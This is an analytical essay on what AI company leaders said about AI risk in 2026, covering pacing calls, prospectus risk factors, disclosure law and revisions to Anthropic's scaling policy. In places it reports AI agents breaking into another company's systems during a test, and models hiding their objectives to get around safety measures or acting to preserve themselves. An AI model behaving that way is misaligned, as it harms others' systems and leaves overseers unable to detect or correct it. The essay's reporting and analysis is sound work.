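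OpenAI used different vocabulary on its website and in its research publications. On the website, "safety" came to cover reliability, security, governance and openness. The research publications kept these subjects more separate, and alignment emerged there as a technical field of its own. Ethics words were also more common in the publications, and two of the three papers that used them most had co-authors from outside OpenAI. The website article with the most mentions of ethics announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included the word. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "ethics and safety", but only seven of them used an ethics word in the text.

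These are yearly totals, so some of the growth may come from OpenAI publishing more. A count can also mislead when a word changes meaning. "Policy" peaked in 2017 and 2018 because engineers use it for the rule a program uses to choose its actions, and it mostly referred to governance only later. Wilfley and colleagues found this by looking at the surrounding phrases.

The study concludes that OpenAI engaged in significant ethics washing, which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. Ethics washing means using talk of ethics as cover, and OpenAI hardly ever mentions ethics. The charge makes more sense if OpenAI uses talk of "safety" in the same way, but showing that would require comparing its language with its decisions, which the study didn't do. The study's more useful finding is that "safety" on OpenAI's website had come to mean mostly checks, tests and procedures. When Altman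 talks about safety to diplomats, he means keeping control of the future. People who hear both uses of the word may assume that the procedures are enough to prevent a loss of control.

### September 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety. He gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was an incident that summer in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He said milder incidents had happened elsewhere,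 including at Anthropic.

His plan had three steps:

- Each company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

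Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and alone. That step would let outsiders see more but would not limit the pace of development. The limits come in the second step, which depends on competitors. Amodei also wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, though someone who read only the headlines might have expected a halt.

Other leaders agreed within hours. According to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026), Altman, Musk and Hassabis all posted in support of a slower pace. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing down. Such agreement between bitter competitors is unusual, but posting in support doesn't commit anyone to a particular pace.

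The following Monday, global share prices dipped as investors considered how a slowdown would affect growth, according to Olson (2026) in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*. The next day, Amodei and Huang spoke back to back at a conference in San Francisco. 정 (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24 that Amodei said people were using only 5% to 10% of AI's potential value, so development and sales could both continue. Huang said there was no need to choose between speed and safety and that no new laws were needed.

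*Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman spoke on 23 September at the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He described two dangers: losing control of the future to AI, and letting AI concentrate power in too few hands. He said no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control.

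Taken literally, that standard would probably require a company to stop training frontier models, because nobody knows how to show that the risk from one is below 0.1%. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. Altman more likely meant that companies should try very hard, which is sensible but not something outsiders can check.

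He also said that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do it again. OpenAI had in fact paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei told the same meeting that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" and that it had "the best track record in the industry" for preventing these risks. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both companies had released new models since their initial calls to pace frontier development. Neither had promised to stop releasing models, so both could continue without breaking a promise.

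AI executives met President Trump at the White House on 29 September, the day after he told the UN that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. At the meeting, Jensen Huang pressed Dario Amodei about his warnings, according to *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026). Amodei could not achieve much of what he wanted without government support.

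### Are the warnings marketing?

Quartz called Amodei's January essay partly a "positioning statement", and the suspicion grew as the share sales approached. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, suggested that the companies were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed capital. Warning of catastrophe does make the product sound powerful. Amodei was plainly promoting Anthropic when he boasted of its track record to the Security Council.

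The timing is weaker evidence of a sales pitch than it looks, however. Amodei testified to the Senate in favour of regulation in July 2023, long before there were shares to sell. The warnings also put the companies at odds with the president, who calls the danger a "HOAX". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed its shares when the market fell on 14 September, so the fall shows little about what the essay did for either company, even if investors heard it as a threat to growth.

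The Next Web suggested that company leaders' warnings about AI might be "reputational insurance", which would let a company say after a disaster that it had warned everyone. That would explain why a company keeps issuing warnings even when they annoy people. This motive is very hard to distinguish from honesty, because an honest company would leave the same record of warnings.

### Are they an attempt at regulatory capture?

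Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have argued that a slowdown negotiated by the leading labs would preserve their lead. Certification would also require lawyers and security teams, which large companies already have and a start-up would have to hire. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, thought Amodei was surely sincere but that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term", which seems about right.

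Amodei's own essay offers some support for the critics' view. He wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or America's lead. Huang claimed that the labs were really "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". He may have meant competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. Amodei did say that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support, but rivals who sincerely wanted to slow down together would face the same legal obstacle.

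Olson reported that sceptics consider the evaluator METR too close to Anthropic, citing financial and personal ties. Even strict rules could favour a company if an evaluator with close ties to it checks both its work and its competitors'.

In their defence, the three leaders aimed their proposals at the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, which would spare most start-ups. Altman told the Security Council that standards should not entrench established companies. Speeches are poor evidence on this question, though, because a rule's burden depends on its details, which companies negotiate in private.

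Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. This lobbying doesn't fit the capture theory well, because a company trying to burden small rivals with paperwork should welcome expensive audits. A simpler explanation, that OpenAI likes regulation in general more than the particular rules proposed, fits better. OpenAI could reply that it wants one national system instead of fifty state systems, a preference all three leaders had stated. One test would be whether it supports an equally strict audit requirement in Congress.

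### Do they distract from present harms?

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from dangers that exist today. "These systems are already used to kill people," she said of military AI. The AP's report listed other subjects that the companies might prefer to avoid, including mass surveillance, hacking by AI agents and the environmental effects of data centres.

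Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one form of this charge in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans before collecting the data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various risks concerned them. They were much more concerned about immediate harms, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms.

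That is good evidence that people can worry about both. But Shoker was complaining about what gets discussed, and legislatures have limited time for AI, so a hearing on one topic can displace a hearing on another. Answering her would require measuring hearings, news coverage or safety spending before and after a wave of warnings. The experiments also measured responses to a few headlines in one sitting, while the public has heard these warnings for years.

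The charge of distraction fits some companies and subjects better than others. Hacking by AI agents was one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down, so he was hardly distracting people from it. Anthropic had also fought the Pentagon in public over surveillance and autonomous weapons. In their September statements, the leaders said much less about data centres, which many communities care about more.

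### November 2026

Two months after supporting Amodei's call for a slowdown, Altman criticised a vision that the press attributed to Anthropic. On 25 November, six days after Anthropic's shares began trading, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described a dispute over whether people should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI. Some people at Anthropic reportedly thought sufficiently advanced systems could eventually take over some decisions. According to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warned against a "handover" of society, and Altman warned against losing "agency and control".

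Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" and that it was "absurd to suggest that I do". He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

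The denial and the original report can both be accurate, because Amodei was describing his own view and the report was partly about his employees' views. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject, so readers couldn't tell whether he had changed his mind or thought others had misread him.

In remarks reported in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it perform particular tasks, such as driving cars or designing cancer drugs, which he said could save many lives. The distinction is much less clear for a system that decides which patients a hospital treats first than for one that drives a car, because making many such decisions starts to look like governing. Anthropic had itself delegated a good deal of work to AI. It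 said Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September and was speeding up work on the next model. Amodei acknowledged that it might make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

Anthropic's rivals had found a way to use its frankness against it. When a company's staff discuss the distant future openly, they will say things that sound alarming when quoted. A competitor can respond by declaring itself on the side of humanity, which requires no sacrifice. If that works, leaders have a reason to say less about what their staff expect.

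### What belief and self-interest predict

Most of what the leaders said in 2026 is what we would expect from either a leader who believed it or one who didn't but wanted to succeed. Both would say that catastrophe is possible, the insincere one to seem responsible and make the product sound powerful. Both would ask for regulation, whether to reduce the danger or to shape the rules. Both would also ask everyone to slow down together, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to competitors. That would worry a leader who feared the competitors' recklessness as well as one who feared their profits.

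Sincere belief and self-interest predict different behavior when a statement goes against the speaker's interests. A leader who believes the warnings would be expected to repeat them to audiences who don't want to hear them, give investors and diplomats roughly the same estimate of the danger, describe the company's own failures as fully as a rival's, and sometimes support a rule that hurts the company more than its competitors. A leader acting from self-interest would be expected to warn more loudly before a fundraising round, attribute most of the danger to others, and propose remedies that burden others.

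The September statements have mixed results on these tests. Amodei acknowledged incidents at Anthropic, but gave much more space to OpenAI's. He committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, which a purely self-interested leader would have less reason to do. However, sceptics think the evaluator he suggested is friendly to Anthropic. Altman had earlier argued that regulation would hinder AI companies, but came to support it in a year when OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. The break-in could have sincerely changed his mind, but it also gave OpenAI an urgent need to look responsible.

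Amodei's change of view about pausing is even harder to interpret. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense. He explained in September 2026 that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, while current models are an "almost endless gold mine" for such research. This is a good argument, and it may well be why he changed his mind. But a leader who cared only about winning would also have opposed a pause in 2023, when Anthropic was trying to catch up with OpenAI's leading model, and supported one in 2026, when Anthropic was at the front.

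## What the companies say about the same dangers in legal documents

An executive who writes an essay about AI can leave out awkward facts and usually risks only criticism, but a company that sells shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the stock market. Most of the statement is the prospectus, which describes the company to investors and must include risk factors, the dangers to the business that make the shares a risky purchase. Anthropic made its registration statement public on 26 October 2026, so readers can now compare Dario Amodei's writing on subjects he chooses with a document the law required him to sign.

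### Who is liable for what

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes it unusually easy to sue over a misleading registration statement. People who bought the shares can sue if the document contained a false statement about something important, or left out something important that the company had to disclose. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, and the company has almost no defence. The executives who signed, the directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they can show that they checked the document with reasonable care. Anthropic had 22 of these banks (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), and each had its own reasons to want the warnings to be complete.

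Essays and interviews come under a looser rule, the SEC's Rule 10b-5. It covers any public statement that misleads investors, but an investor who sues under it must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission breaks this rule only if it makes something the speaker did say misleading. Amodei could therefore publish a long essay on bioweapons without mentioning his company's legal troubles, but leaving them out of a prospectus would expose the company to a lawsuit.

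Lawyers respond by listing every danger they can think of. A warning does the company little harm, since investors expect warnings, and if the share price later falls, the company can point to the warning. Lawyers have also learned not to describe something as a possibility when it has already happened. The federal appeals court that covers California let investors' suits against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023 go ahead, partly over warnings about data problems that the companies allegedly knew they already had. That is probably why Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

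A list made for this purpose can't show how likely each danger is or whether the signers worry about it. A lawyer at Anthropic who dismissed the risk of human extinction would still include it, because Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan noted, and leaving it out would be hard to defend in court. The SEC doesn't vouch for the contents, and Anthropic had to print on the cover that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Statements about what has already happened are more useful to outsiders than warnings about what might, because someone can check those statements and the company is liable if they are wrong.

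### What Anthropic told investors

Journalists had been anticipating this document since the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) pointed out the next day that the company would soon have to describe the same risk to the SEC. Semafor wrote a parody that offered investors no guarantee that the products would not "precipitate the collapse of civilization".

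The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing fill about 90 of roughly 300 pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), and make up about 30% of the text, according to Chakravorti's *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026). Large American companies average about 13 pages of risks in their annual reports, a figure cited in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025). The length alone is weak evidence of unusual candour, because a first share sale usually calls for more disclosure than an annual report and much of Anthropic's list covers ordinary subjects such as competition and regulation.

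The sentence that made headlines is more qualified than the headlines were. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", as well as by regulators and others, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This reports that some people are worried without committing the company to agreeing with them. The danger is also conditional on people developing and running the systems without "appropriate safeguards, oversight, and security measures". Anthropic conceded elsewhere that its own safeguards "are incomplete" and "may fail to operate as intended", which weakens any reassurance a reader might take from that condition. Together, the two passages are much more worrying for an investor than either is alone.

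Anthropic was blunter in other passages, writing that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could provide "meaningful assistance to malicious actors" who want chemical or biological weapons. This claim is about the company's existing products, and it would be very odd for the company to make it up. Anthropic also warned that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" because of misalignment, errors in their objectives or what it called self-preserving behaviours.

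The most technical warning, about measuring alignment, may be the most important. Nolan reported that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives or behaviour, and that the company said its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". Its models also do a growing share of its research, "including our safety research", and Anthropic warned that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. Anthropic could therefore lose the ability to detect a problem as it gets worse. Insurance may not help, since the damage from a catastrophe could exceed what "the insurance industry in the aggregate" can cover.

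The political warnings are also unusually specific. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic told investors that its public positions and "statements by our executives" had drawn criticism from "influential political figures" and might continue to do so. It said the consequences could include investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and unfavourable visa decisions for its staff. The filing doesn't name President Trump, who had mockingly called Amodei a "perfect little angel" in September. Anthropic also disclosed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, its court fight with the Pentagon and the possible return of export controls. It said it had supported political groups and expected to continue.

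The company's list of risks also includes Amodei's own reputation, which Nolan counted among the five that stood out. The company warned shareholders that they could lose money if he says something that angers the president or frightens customers. Chakravorti noticed a related warning that the company's public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Anthropic's lawyers therefore regard his essays as a legal risk and have a reason to ask him to tone them down.

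### The same points in Amodei's essays

In January 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he believed humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He criticised "doomerism", by which he meant treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way, but told readers to face the situation "squarely and without illusions". The essay's tone is more alarmed than the prospectus's but also more hopeful, since he wrote that he believed deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. The main difference is that Amodei sets out the danger as his own belief, while the prospectus attributes it to unnamed people who have raised concerns.

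His September essay called today's models a "gold mine" for alignment research, while the company's prospectus warns that stronger models may make alignment harder to measure. Both can be true, because a model capable enough to be worth studying may also be able to hide things from researchers. But an investor who read only the essay would be more optimistic about the research than one who read only the risk factors.

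The widest gap concerns AI that speeds up its own development. In September, Amodei gave this as his first reason for slowing down. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an AI commentator's close reading, concluded that having AI build better AI ("closing the loop") is the company's core business plan. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The plan gives the company a strong commercial reason to pursue work that its chief executive had said might outrun human control. It doesn't contradict his essay, because he had not promised to give up such work and wanted limits that would apply to everyone.

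Mowshowitz found that in the prospectus, as in the September essay, Anthropic promises to admit outside evaluators unilaterally but leaves slowing down to an industry-wide agreement.

The law can't explain all of the difference in tone. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, who writes as So8res and campaigns against building superintelligence, complained about an interview that Amodei gave in September. According to Soares, when Anderson Cooper asked whether Amodei earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to an answer by saying that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Soares is a committed opponent and chose the clip he described. If his account is fair, though, Amodei was milder on television than in his essays, even though section 11 did not apply to the interview. He may simply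 adjust to his audience, as most people do.

### Extreme warnings or mild ones

Nolan called the prospectus "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company planning to go public. Two days later, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He objected that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter, and wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible.

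Nolan and Mowshowitz disagree mainly because Nolan was comparing the document with other prospectuses, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. Hardly any other company warns that its product might end humanity. But "concerns have been raised" is very mild next to Evan Hubinger's estimate that the chance of extinction within a decade is more than 10%.

Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic played down how much it would sacrifice for safety. That would be strange to hide from investors, who could complain later if the company gave up profits without warning. The cover does identify Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. But an investor could read that and still not know whether Anthropic would delay a model for a week or a year.

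Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, also complained that the prospectus describes harms only as costs to Anthropic. He found that it mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions workers losing their skills. He would like the company to publish a separate statement of the risks to everyone else. He has a stake in the idea, because he runs a public register of AI harms that would help fill such a statement, but he is right that a prospectus is meant to cover risks to the company. If an AI system wrongly accuses someone of fraud, the prospectus won't cover that harm unless the person is likely to sue.

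### The amendments and OpenAI's filing

Anthropic had submitted a confidential draft to the SEC on 1 June and announced it at the time (Anthropic, 2026). A company has to correct its registration statement as facts change before the sale, and Anthropic filed its first public amendment on 2 November, a week after the original public filing. Most of the changes were financial, but Rijo also found new wording about the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. The company now said it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

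This is more informative than most risk factors because it refers to a defined threshold and rests on internal estimates, and because outsiders can later check whether the company declared that it had reached the threshold. The same amendment put Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, at about $895.4 billion. Commitments that large make it harder for the company to slow down if its own framework requires it.

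Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share on 10 November (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing*) and eventually charged $83 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The warnings evidently didn't put buyers off, and many of them had probably already heard the same warnings from Amodei.

OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, has no public prospectus. It submitted a confidential filing in June, but Sam Altman later ruled out a listing in 2026. A company that files confidentially must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors, so OpenAI can keep its risk factors private until it decides to sell shares. If OpenAI goes public, its lawyers will have to reconcile those risk factors with Altman's statement that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable.

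### What other companies disclose

Anthropic looks more forthcoming when we compare it with companies in general. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected more than 30,000 annual reports that over 7,000 American companies filed with the SEC for 2020 to 2024. They searched for words such as "machine learning" and "chatbot", and checked 385 of the matches by hand. All but two were about AI. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, although the average was only 2.7 sentences per company. A quarter of all companies listed AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business.

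The researchers then read 444 sentences from 50 companies, including ten of the largest technology firms. Legal risks such as new regulation took up the most space, followed by the risk of falling behind competitors. None of the 50 disclosed anything about dangerous AI abilities, job losses or environmental damage. The big technology firms tended to blame harm on outsiders who misuse their models, and seldom on how they had built them. Anthropic's prospectus did both, so its warnings about its own models stand out more than its warnings about criminals. The researchers judged much of the language to be stock phrases that would suit any company, but they had no systematic way to measure this.

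In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked beyond securities filings. They gathered 539 documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900, including an annual report from each company and any policies or web pages about AI. A language model marked passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and people checked the results. A company only had to recognise that a risk existed, not say what it was doing about it.

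Of the largest 100 companies, 32 acknowledged none of the risks. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, with a margin of error from 54% to 70%. This doesn't conflict with the 43% in the other study, where more than half of American companies were also silent about AI risk. The two studies counted different things, though. A company that warned only about the cost of complying with new AI laws would count in the first study but probably not in the second.

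Companies were no more likely to mention the risks that experts considered most severe. Among the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment. None of the 100 acknowledged that companies might race to build AI at the expense of safety. A leader's public warnings don't necessarily appear in the company's documents. Alphabet was eligible for the top 100, and Demis Hassabis, then head of its AI laboratory, had signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

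Saeri and colleagues admit that disclosure is an imperfect guide to what a company does. A company may manage a risk well without disclosing it, or copy a competitor's list of risks and do nothing about them. They collected the documents in early 2026, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed its shares, so the study includes neither company. It therefore can't show whether the companies best known for their warnings put more in writing than Alphabet or Meta.

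### Laws against misleading safety claims

Section 11 protects only people who bought shares. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers what AI companies tell anyone, whether in an essay or a filing. It bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how they manage that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own safety framework. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

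The law makes an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A chief executive who had talked himself into believing that a model was safe might meet the first condition but not the second, so the law can cover self-deception as well as lies. It would be much harder to use against a forecast than against a false claim to have finished a particular test before release, because nobody can prove that a 10% chance of extinction is false.

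A large developer that breaks the rule faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a single maximum penalty would equal about eight minutes of its revenue. The embarrassment of losing a case in California might well hurt more than the fine. By contrast, damages under section 11 can in principle reach the full $81.3 billion the public paid.

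Anthropic publicly endorsed the bill, even though it could punish the company for its own statements. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, gives the company less credit because it had opposed a stronger California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Shortly before that veto, however, Amodei wrote that the benefits of an amended version probably outweighed its costs.

Consumer law fills some of the gaps. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims that would matter to an ordinary customer, and states have similar laws. The government doesn't usually have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Courts tend to excuse vague boasts because they assume no sensible customer relies on them. "We take safety seriously" would probably survive a challenge, but a specific claim such as "we tested this model with children for six months" would have to be true.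 Florida's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman could show how far a state can go in holding a frontier company to its reassurances. The suit also puts Altman, who gives many of those reassurances, at personal legal risk. The complaint contains only allegations, though, and is not by itself evidence that either of them misled anyone.

Regulators have punished companies for misleading claims about AI, but mostly for exaggerating what it could do. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a combined $400,000 for overstating their use of AI. The closest case about safety came that September, when Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI software to hospitals. The state had accused Pieces of misleading claims about how rarely its product invented facts. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. No frontier AI company is known to have paid a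 penalty for a false statement about catastrophic risk, under SB 53 or any other law.

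## What happens to public safety promises after they are made

California can fine a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework, but a developer that expects to break the framework can rewrite it first. The difference between breaking a promise and weakening it therefore matters. A company breaks a promise when it does something the current wording forbids or misses a deadline the promise set. It weakens a promise when it changes the wording to require less of itself. People who relied on the promise may feel cheated either way, but a company that announces the change in advance at least gives them time to object, resign or campaign for a law.

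Companies usually announce a safety promise first and write down the details, including definitions and exceptions, afterward. Their staff also explain to outsiders what the promise means, sometimes in stronger terms than the document uses. When the promise later becomes hard to keep, the company keeps it, revises it or stops mentioning it. Anthropic's promise to pause development is the easiest to follow because the company has published every version.

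### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on those that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed its own models at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone. Before training one, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them. Before the company released one, experts had to try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it. If Anthropic's models improved faster than its protections, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

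Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's framework. The details suggested that the company meant it. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also rejected the excuse that a rival might be just as dangerous, writing in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. It allowed itself to loosen the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe.

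However, the board could change the policy at any time after consulting the trust that chooses most of its members. An outsider could therefore read the policy as a binding rule or as a statement of current plans.

Some Anthropic employees encouraged people to read the company's policy as a binding promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reproduced an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic obviously hadn't read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus. Nobody can check those private conversations, and Habryka is a long-standing critic, but Hubinger made his comments in public.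 Hubinger later explained that he had meant only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change. His words allow that reading, though someone he had just scolded for doubting the policy would probably have heard a firmer promise.

In October 2024, Anthropic loosened its safety policy to allow for what rivals might do. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, traced the change to a footnote in the policy's second version. Under the footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, though it would admit the danger and press the US government to regulate. The exception was easy to miss because it was on page 13 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), while the opening page still described a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable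 of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

### Early tests

Anthropic broke some minor promises in the policy's first year and reported them itself. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists a round of tests that finished three days late and other tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Few people would lose trust in a company over a three-day delay, but it was strictly a broken promise, unlike the later and far more important change to the pause.

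Anthropic's commitments faced a harder test in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it was the first Anthropic model to trigger the level 3 protections, after evaluators found it might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic released the model with those protections, including software that screens what users ask and what the model answers. To its credit, the company accepted this burden as a precaution, even though it wasn't sure the model had crossed the threshold.

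But Anthropic had also changed its rules shortly before the release. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for level 4 before it trained a level 3 model. It dropped that promise on 31 March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. On 14 May, about a week before the release, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with regular access to the weights. It reasoned that terrorists were more likely to trick the public version of a model into helping them than to steal the weights through an employee. Both explanations are plausible, but an outsider who saw only the dates would still suspect that the company had found it couldn't meet the old standard in time.

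By early 2026 Anthropic was close to a different threshold, for models that could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. On 10 February it announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". The requirements for reaching it were not especially demanding. Anthropic already had the necessary security, and otherwise had to write a detailed case that it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. The requirements for the next threshold were harder to meet. If AI began to accelerate AI progress dramatically, the policy required security that could keep out the intelligence services of hostile states.

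### The February 2026 revision

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole document with a new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing protections in the first group and moved the strictest requirements, including security against states, to the second. It wrote of these stricter requirements that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

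Anthropic still promised to delay development in two situations. If it has a clear lead over every competitor, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it loses the lead. If all the competitors at the frontier can make such an argument, it will delay until it can match them. Both promises apply only to models capable enough to automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Neither covers a close race in which at least one company is careless, which is the situation Anthropic's leaders usually describe when they explain why slowing down alone is so hard.

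In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and better models were available by the time such studies finished.
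- Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- Some of the protections it might need for more capable models were probably beyond any single company. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

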